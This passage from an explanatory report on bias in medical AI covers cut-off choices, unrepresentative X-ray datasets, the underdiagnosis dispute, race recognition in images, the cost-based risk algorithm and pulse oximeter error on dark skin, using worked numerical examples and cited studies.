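Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The left side is the net number of errors that a small step down adds in A, and the right side is the net number it removes in B.

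| Training data | Cut-off | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Specificity in A | Specificity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from A | 0.92 | 86% | 53% | 82% | 97% |
| Equal numbers | 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 69% | 93% |
| Each group separately | 1 in A, 0 in B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Training on equal numbers from each group narrows the gap in sensitivity from 33 points to 24, but only a cut-off suited to each group closes it. With equal numbers, both groups have the same total error, 19%, but most of the errors in A are false alarms and most of those in B are missed cases. Balancing the training data also raises the overall error from 17% to 19% in a population that is 90% A.

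Every label in this example is correct, and the marker separates ill from healthy people equally well in both groups. The cut-off would still be 0.92 with ten times as many patients in the same proportions, or with a representative sample if group B makes up a tenth of the population.

### Bias, variance and noise

Most clinical models have far more freedom than a single cut-off. A large neural network can learn a different rule for each group, provided it can tell the groups apart and has seen enough members of each. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to work out which obstacle is causing a gap. They apply the split into bias, variance and noise to each group separately, and then subtract:

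gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

Each term is the amount of error that its source adds, so the bias does not need to be squared. Noise here is the error that no method could avoid with the available variables. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula uses a method's most common answer over many training sets instead of the average, and it weights the noise and variance terms because one error sometimes cancels another.

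In the blood-marker example, no method that uses only the marker can have an error rate below 16% in either group. Group B's error rate under the 0.92 cut-off is 25%. The extra nine percentage points are bias, because they come from using the same cut-off for both groups.

More data of the same kind reduces only the variance. Chen and colleagues describe this with a learning curve for each group:

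error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The number of training cases from the group is *n*, while α sets how high the curve starts and β sets how fast it falls. The floor, δ, is the noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data. To lower it, developers need a more flexible model, which can reduce bias, or new variables, which can reduce noise. If the noise differs between groups and developers can't measure new variables, they can equalise the errors only by making predictions worse for the group with less noise.

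In a test on American census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. From curves fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap between the sexes of about four percentage points in missed high earners and eight in false positives.

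In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group increased the error in every group the researchers tried it on. Each model had fewer cases to learn from and could not use patterns the groups share, so any reduction in statistical bias was smaller than the increase in variance.

The precautions that developers take against variance can also harm small groups. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, explain that a model that avoids fitting the peculiarities of a few patients will tend to give them predictions close to the average. It then misses the unusual cases in the group, who may need attention most.

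### Who is missing from clinical datasets

More than half of published clinical AI models use data from the United States or China, according to Cross and colleagues, and many of the datasets contain a larger share of non-Hispanic white patients than the general population does. Research on bias has the same problem. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that tried to detect or reduce bias in models built on health records. Eighteen used American data, and nine of those used versions of MIMIC, a database from one Boston hospital.

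Chest X-rays are the best-documented case because researchers everywhere use the same few public collections. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, give the make-up of five of them, from which these percentages follow:

| Collection | Place | Images | Female | Aged 0–18 | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | 48% | none | 16% |
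| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 223,458 | 41% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| NIH | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | 44% | 5% | not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 50% | 3% | not recorded |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | 42% | 24% | not recorded |

About 81% of the images come from the United States and under 1% from Vietnam. None come from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Children and teenagers appear in 1.4% of the images, and patients aged about 60 or older appear in just over half. In the two collections that record race, 59% of the images are of white patients, 12% of Black patients and 6% of Asian patients. The other three collections don't record race, so researchers can't use them to check a model for racial gaps.

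Women are a sizeable minority in most of these collections, but they have been less well represented in heart research. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023) note in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that developers trained many cardiovascular risk models mainly on men, which made the models inaccurate for women, whose symptoms and risk factors can differ.

Patients are often missing from training data for practical reasons. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) looked for bias in a Spanish national project on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, and one study recruited at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. The Parkinson's study had few women in their eighties. Healthy older people were hard to find, so the comparison groups were younger than the patients. A model trained on such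 data might learn to recognise age instead of disease, much as the covid-19 models could learn to tell adults from children.

The number of patients from each group in the training data shows where a performance gap is likely but not how large it will be. Cross and colleagues report that melanoma models trained mostly on images of light skin do worse on dark skin. Yet *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) found that an uneven mix of skin tones in one image collection did not always produce a biased model. The largest group does not always get the best predictions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients in the MIMIC database. White patients made up 71% of the sample and Hispanic patients only 3%, but the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates although they died at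 similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another.

Cross and colleagues cite a different study of deaths in the same database that attributed sensitivities as low as 25% to uneven racial representation. Both results can be right, because when about one patient in ten dies, a model that predicts survival for nearly everyone has a low error rate but misses most of the deaths.

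Balancing group sizes in the training data may not reduce a model's bias if a shortage of data did not cause it. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024) describes a study of 109,490 adult outpatients in which models of ten-year heart risk detected a smaller share of the women who went on to develop disease than of the men. Resampling the training data by group size did not significantly reduce the bias. Another model in the review predicted heart failure from electrocardiograms with an AUC of 0.80 in younger patients and 0.66 in older ones. Older people are seldom scarce in hospital data, so that gap probably has more to do with noise, for example because they have more illnesses that alter the heart's electrical signal.

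### Changing the balance of men and women

To isolate the effect of representation, researchers have to vary it while holding everything else constant. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this with the NIH collection in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest conditions on data that was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Every split of the data held 48,568 images, with as many cases of each condition among women as among men. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and got consistent results with two other network designs and with the CheXpert collection.

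Networks trained on one sex had consistently lower AUCs when tested on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But networks trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not detectably reduce performance for women, presumably because much of what a network must learn to recognize a collapsed lung is the same in both sexes.

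The networks trained on men ranked women less well, so changing the cut-off would not have fixed the problem. In the blood-marker example, by contrast, the AUC is 0.92 in both groups wherever the cut-off lies, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Reporting only the AUC for each group would therefore hide a gap in sensitivity as large as 86% against 53%.

The public X-ray collections are between 41% and 50% female, much closer to balance than the one-to-three ratio at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a significant drop in performance. If models trained on these collections work less well for women, a shortage of women in the data is unlikely to be the main reason.

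### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Chest X-ray models seem to miss disease more often in women. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three datasets, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH, both separately and combined. Together the datasets held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The researchers focused on the label "no finding", which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". They trained each network five times and used the same cut-off for all patients.

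In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more frequent in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often underdiagnosed even more. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. CheXpert and the combined data also showed higher rates in women and younger patients. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest in men and in patients over 80, but very few images of patients over 80 were available for testing, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

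Groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively classifying these patients as healthy, since random error would have raised both rates. Random error alone explains the pattern poorly, but applying a single cut-off to groups that differ also produces it. In the blood-marker example, group B has a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 97%, even though the labels are correct and B's illnesses are missed only because of where the cut-off is placed.

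Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised an objection of this kind. They argued that the groups could differ in three ways:

- Population shift: one group is more numerous than another, or differs from it in characteristics such as age.
- Prevalence shift: diseases are more common in one group than in another.
- Annotation shift: wrong labels are more common in one group, for instance because doctors miss its illnesses more often.

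In CheXpert, the prevalence of "no finding" among women differed by race and age. The label applied to 7% of white women, 9% of Asian women and 9% of Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applied to 15% of white women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women.

Differences in how common illness is can produce a large gap in underdiagnosis, even when a marker behaves identically in every group. Suppose the marker averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill ones, and a model correctly combines it with the illness rate in the patient's group, calling the patient ill if the resulting probability exceeds 50%. The model misses 1.1% of ill patients in a group where 93% are ill, like the white women over 40, and 4.8% in a group where 79% are ill, like the Black women under 40. The second rate is more than four times the first, although the model is perfectly calibrated and makes the fewest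 possible errors in each group. Separate cut-offs closed the gap in the blood-marker example only because half of each group was ill.

Bernhardt and colleagues also criticised the test data, because a random split gives the test images the same kind of faulty labels as the training images. A model that has learned doctors' habit of missing disease in one group may then look accurate for that group, while a model that correctly spots the missed disease is marked wrong. In addition, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and for "no finding" these labels agreed only modestly with radiologists' own.

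The objection shows that the measured gaps have several possible causes, which call for different remedies. It does not show that the models were fair, nor do Bernhardt and colleagues claim that it does. Developers can often correct for differences in population or prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs, but they probably need new labels if the existing ones are wrong. The reversal in the NIH data also suggests that the gaps depend heavily on who is in a dataset and how its owners labelled it.

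Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that unequal underdiagnosis puts patients at a disadvantage even when differences in prevalence cause it, because a patient whom the software wrongly sends to the back of the queue waits just as long. They also doubted that a separate cut-off for each group was a good solution. Estimates for small groups are unreliable, each added characteristic multiplies the number of cut-offs, and people do not always describe their race in the same way. Equalising missed cases across groups can also create a large gap in false alarms.

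### Recognising race in an image

A model can treat groups differently only if something in its input distinguishes them. Radiologists generally assumed that X-rays don't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance remained strong on images from other hospitals.

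The team then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diseases with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference. A single square from a three-by-three grid usually worked almost as well as the whole image, and some information about race remained in images shrunk to four by four pixels. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site could still recognise race, so differences in equipment are unlikely to be the explanation.

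These tests rule out several simple explanations but don't identify the real one, which could be a combination of weak signals. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately. The race predictions carried over poorly to another hospital and seemed to rest on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. The ability to predict race may therefore vary with the type of image. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

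Leaving race out of the inputs does not stop a model from using it. If a disease is more frequent among Black patients in the training data, a network can lower its error by detecting which patients are Black and raising their scores. Race then works as a shortcut, like the letter in the corner of hospital A's X-rays, and will cause errors wherever the disease is distributed differently across racial groups.

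### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

A model that can recognise a patient's group does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether the two are connected. They used six methods to train 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to predict four labels, including an enlarged heart and "no finding". To measure how much demographic information a model held, they froze the part that turns an image into a set of numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from those numbers.

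Models that held more information about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For the "no finding" label, the correlation between the age information in a model and its gap between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 was 0.82. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

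These correlations are consistent with a demographic shortcut but do not establish one in every case. Age is medically related to many heart and lung diseases. A model that accounts for how common a disease is at a patient's age will miss a different share of cases among old patients than among young ones, as in the calculation with the two groups of women. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some demographic variables directly cause disease, and that removing all reliance on them would be undesirable in those cases.

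At the hospital that supplied the training data, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart. Methods that give more weight to poorly served groups, or remove demographic information, could close that gap with little loss of AUC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps tended to have calibration that differed more between groups.

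The team then tested the models on a combination of five other collections. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For five of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and for three more there was only a weak positive correlation between the two.

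Moving a model to a new hospital can harm one group more than another. A "no finding" model trained at Stanford had practically no gap between the sexes there. On images from Boston, the rate of wrongly cleared cases rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction that balances errors for one hospital's patients, equipment and labelling habits won't necessarily balance them at another.

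Developers can still improve their chances by picking the models that hold the least demographic information. When the researchers did this, the average gap at new hospitals was smaller than when they picked the models with the smallest gap in Boston. This fits the idea that a shortcut is a local pattern that models work better without. But the result is an average over 42 settings, so a hospital that wants to know how a model performs on its own patients has to test it on them.

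### Models that learn from radiologists' reports

The networks described so far learned from a fixed list of labels. A newer kind, the vision-language model, learns by matching images with the reports that accompany them, and can then look for any condition a user describes. Doctors write those reports, so the model may still inherit human bias even though it needs no separate disease labels.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model of this kind trained on the MIMIC-CXR images and their reports. On 666 CheXpert images, it roughly matched or outperformed three certified radiologists, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. Its rate of missed cases varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did. The sample contains few ill patients of any given race and sex, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but a Vietnamese image collection also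 provided evidence that the model's gaps were larger than the radiologists'.

The Spanish images allowed a wider check because they are labelled for many more conditions. Of 48 findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well, 31 had a gap of more than five percentage points between men and women in the share of cases missed. Forty-five had a gap of more than 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points for multiple nodules, is based on only 102 images.

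CheXzero also held more demographic information than radiologists can see in X-rays. On 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group, a simple classifier using the model's internal representations identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists with over ten years' experience did little better than chance. The model never received race labels, so it must have learned this from the images and reports.

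Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on labels. The two were about equally accurate on MIMIC-CXR, but CheXzero had smaller gaps there. On the four collections from other hospitals, the conventional network generally had smaller gaps.

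## What if the recorded diagnosis or measurement is wrong for some groups?

Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that a model can look accurate for a group whose illnesses doctors often miss, because the test records have the same gaps as the training records.

Suppose doctors record a disease in 90% of the people in group A who have it and in 60% of those in group B, and never record it in a healthy person. Among patients with a certain set of symptoms, half of each group has the disease. The records will show it in 45% of these patients in A and 30% in B. A model that is trained on the records and can tell the groups apart will predict risks of 45% and 30%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated against the records, but they understate the true risk of 50% by 5 percentage points in A and 20 in B. More data recorded in the same way would not correct this.

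Adjusting a model to match faulty records can make it less accurate. If the model's inputs don't distinguish the groups, and 90% of the patients come from group A, it will estimate a 43.5% risk for everyone with these symptoms. Developers who compare that estimate with the 30% recorded in group B will conclude that the model overestimates risk there. If they lower the estimate for B to 30%, they move it further from the true 50%.

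In this example, the label has less construct validity in group B than in group A. The same can be true of a measurement that the model takes as an input, or of a proxy, which is a variable that developers use in place of one that is harder to measure.

### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

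In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. Its makers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

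The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score, *R*, went on to have the same average outcome, *Y*:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The answer depended on which outcome they used.

| Outcome, at a similar score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
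| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost, because its makers had trained it to predict cost, but it was badly calibrated for health. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. But blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

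Both results follow from a difference in spending. Annual costs were $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To use invented numbers, if the health system spends $2,000 a year on each condition in white patients and $1,600 in Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient. Predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap.

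Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poor patients, even those with insurance, may struggle to get to a clinic because of transport, work or child care. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or receive worse treatment from them. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

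### Three labels compared

To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The larger figure, often quoted as what a fair algorithm would achieve, comes from a simulation that no hospital could reproduce when choosing patients, because the swap used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models that differed only in their label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table gives the share of each outcome accounted for by patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, and the percentage of those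 patients who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had almost as much avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) as those selected by the model trained on total costs, and the proportion who were Black was nearly twice as high. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label over another.

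Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

### What happened after 2019

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same data and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on past data, and how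 much patients gained depends on what the company and its customers put into use.

In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. In a 2023 interview, Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, he said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the same bias. He discussed the subject again in June 2026 on a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF. According to the summary of KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), the discussion covered how far the industry had come and emphasised that the context around data determines whether AI is useful and fair. In the 2019 study, for example, the hospital had recorded its patients' costs accurately, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of need.

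### Oxygen readings and skin colour

An input can also be less accurate for one group than for another. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines two beams of light through the skin and measures how much of each the tissue absorbs to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs some of the light. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* traces concern about the resulting errors to a 1990 report.

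The problem drew wide attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with direct measurements from arterial blood samples. They looked for hidden low oxygen, or occult hypoxaemia, which *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines as a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter shows more than 92%. In two large groups of hospital patients, occult hypoxaemia was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

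Later studies mostly find a difference in the same direction, but its size varies. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, readings were too high by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in white children. Hidden low oxygen affected 9.6% of readings in Black children and 5.8% in white children. The averages differ by less than one point, but a small shift can push many more readings past a fixed threshold. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists several studies in which hidden low oxygen was two or three times as common in Black patients, and one notable exception.

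*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, objects that nearly all the recent clinical studies pool oximeters from several manufacturers. A hospital therefore cannot use their averages to judge how its own model performs. This is a fair objection, but it does not help a patient whose hospital uses one of the worse devices, or a researcher whose data do not record which device took each reading.

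Adding a fixed correction for Black patients would be a poor solution. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that readings from Black patients were less precise as well as more biased. Even when a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood sample, a later normal reading was less reassuring if the patient was Black. A fixed correction would lower the average error but leave the extra scatter. Race is also a crude stand-in for skin colour, which varies widely among people who describe their race in the same way.

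### Delayed treatment and the FDA's response

During the covid-19 pandemic, doctors used oxygen thresholds to define severe disease and decide who should receive certain treatments, so an overestimated reading could make a patient appear ineligible. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* describes earlier work by the same research group, in which overestimation delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients were eligible. That work estimated arterial oxygen with a statistical model, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with blood samples.

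It is harder to establish how much harm the delays caused. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) linked the errors to organ dysfunction and death. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than other patients, but found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial disparities in the clinical effects. There were few studies, and they typically used separate steps to measure how common hidden low oxygen was and how patients with it fared.

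The US Food and Drug Administration has been slow to change its advice on testing oximeters. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. An overall average can easily hide errors in such a small group. Suppose a device passes if its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is at most 3 percentage points. If the errors are 2 points in eight light-skinned people and 5 points in two dark-skinned people, the result is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9, and the device passes.

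Many manufacturers may not have tested their pulse oximeters on a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters*, only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some companies may have done this testing without mentioning it in the summary.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter of them in each, Healthcare Dive reported. Researchers would assess skin tone by eye against a ten-shade scale and also measure it objectively. The draft is not binding and does not yet represent the agency's official position. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA put the final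 version on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year in October 2026. The agency publishes documents on that list only if resources permit.

Some companies have moved ahead of the guidance. Medtronic announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared a new oximeter system, which the company had tested on people with the full range of skin tones. But hospitals will probably keep using older devices for years, and no new device can correct the readings already stored in their databases.

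### From an oxygen reading to a severity score

Doctors often combine measurements into a score of how ill a patient is, so a faulty reading can change the score. A recent example is sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. One common method counts a breathing disturbance towards the severity score only if the oximeter shows a drop in blood oxygen of at least four percentage points.

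This count goes wrong if the oximeter's error grows as oxygen falls, a pattern that earlier laboratory work found in dark-skinned volunteers. Suppose a patient's true saturation drops from 95% to 90%, but the device shows a drop from 96% to 93%. The device has recorded a five-point fall as three points, so the disturbance does not count. An oximeter that always read three points too high would not affect the count, because the error would cancel when one reading was subtracted from another.

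*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a study of two large American cohorts. The researchers first identified breathing disturbances from airflow, which is measured without an oximeter. The share of these that also met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. If a white patient had 16 qualifying disturbances an hour, a Black patient with the same airflow would have about 12.6, so only the white patient would meet the cut-off of 15 for moderate disease.

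The study could not compare the readings with the true oxygen level, so part of the difference may be physiological. But two other findings make measurement error more plausible. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, that score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with these outcomes.

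The effect of a faulty measurement depends on whether a model uses it as an input or as a label. Suppose a model predicts deaths, which hospitals record accurately, and uses oximeter readings as an input. If Black patients with a reading of 93% die more often than white patients with the same reading, a model that can recognise race may learn to assign them a higher risk. This compensates for the average error, but the model still cannot identify which of those patients have dangerously low oxygen, because the reading no longer contains that information. In learning-curve terms, the noise is greater for Black patients, and more data cannot remove it.

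If the label is a severity score calculated from the same oximeter, the model cannot correct for the device's error, even on average. It will learn to underestimate how sick Black patients are, and testing it against the same score will make those underestimates look accurate. The error can also affect who enters a trial that enrols only people whose reading is below 92%. A Black volunteer may have to be sicker than a white one to qualify, so the two groups will differ in ways the recorded readings do not show.

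### Learning from patients' reports of knee pain

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used a different label. Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joints, report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists have given their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may not capture damage that affects Black patients more often.

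A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have missed anything the radiologists overlook, so the team instead trained one to predict the patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. They then measured how much of the racial difference in pain each severity measure accounted for. For example, if Black patients report 10 points more pain than other patients on average, and 9.1 points more than other patients with the same grade, the grade accounts for 9% of the difference.

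The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference and the network's predictions for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. The network's advantage depended on a racially and socioeconomically diverse training set. The choice of label also mattered, because the network could not have learned which features were painful from a diverse set of X-rays labeled only with the radiologists' grades.

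Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise race in X-rays, which raises a possible objection to the 43%. A network could predict more pain for Black patients without finding any additional damage in their knees. Its predictions would then account for part of the racial gap only by repeating it. A diverse training set would help a network learn this shortcut too. To separate the two explanations, researchers can test whether the predictions also track pain among patients of the same race, where recognising race is no help. If they do, the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out.

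Pain reports are imperfect too, because two people with the same damage may choose different numbers on a questionnaire, and mood or previous treatment can influence the answer. But knee treatment is meant in large part to relieve pain, so a patient's report is closer to the model's purpose than a radiologist's grade is.

### How to choose a label

Developers can begin with the decision the model will support. The care programme needed to find patients who would benefit from extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assumed the people with the greatest needs would benefit most, and then used cost as a proxy for need. Either step can fail on its own. A model that identified the sickest patients perfectly might still choose some whom extra nursing could not help.

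Developers can also trace how a condition gets into the data and ask at each step whether one group is more likely to drop out. An illness appears as a cost only if the patient seeks care, gets an appointment, receives treatment and generates a bill. A diagnosis requires fewer steps, but a clinician still has to see the patient and recognise the disease, and can make errors of judgement in doing so. A blood test is more objective, but results exist only for people whose doctor ordered one.

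If several labels seem reasonable, developers can train a model on each and compare the people selected, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The comparison shows how much the choice of label changes who is selected, though not which label is right. Developers can also combine labels, but an index that includes cost will retain some of the bias in cost.

A label without error may not exist. No single measurement covers every aspect of health. Hospitals record deaths reliably, but whether a patient dies depends on the treatment as well as the illness, and many serious diseases seldom kill during a study. Even a specialist's reading of a biopsy is a judgement with which other specialists may disagree.

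Developers can check a measurement against others that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Airflow and heart rate do not depend on how light passes through skin, so they were a useful check on the oximeter. Diagnoses and laboratory results are a weaker check on each other, because both leave out people who never see a doctor. To learn how ill those people are, researchers have to examine a sample of the whole population.

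## How do clinicians' errors of judgement enter models and studies of them?

Specialists who disagree about a biopsy may differ only by chance. Other errors of judgement follow a pattern, which a model can learn if the diagnoses in its training data contain it. Clinicians can also err when deciding whether to trust a model's advice, and researchers can err when testing how well clinicians and models work together.

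### Errors in the diagnoses that models learn from

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, such as a first impression or a referring doctor's guess. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Suppose a breathless patient arrives with a note that mentions heart failure. The doctor diagnoses heart failure and doesn't order a scan for the real cause, a blood clot in the lungs. The records now contain a wrong label and no test result to contradict it. If doctors do this often, a model trained on the records will learn to make the same mistake. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, describe this as a model inheriting the errors of past medical decisions.

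Doctors who label images for a dataset may know what an earlier doctor found. This often makes their labels more accurate, because an earlier report is evidence. But if the report was wrong and the second doctor relies on it, the dataset will contain two matching diagnoses that look like independent confirmation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to wrong diagnoses as cognitive biases do, and that training doctors to avoid those biases has had inconsistent results.

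Developers often ask several doctors to label each case. If *k* readers share a bias *b* and also make independent errors with variance σ², the average of their scores has

average squared error = b² + σ²/k

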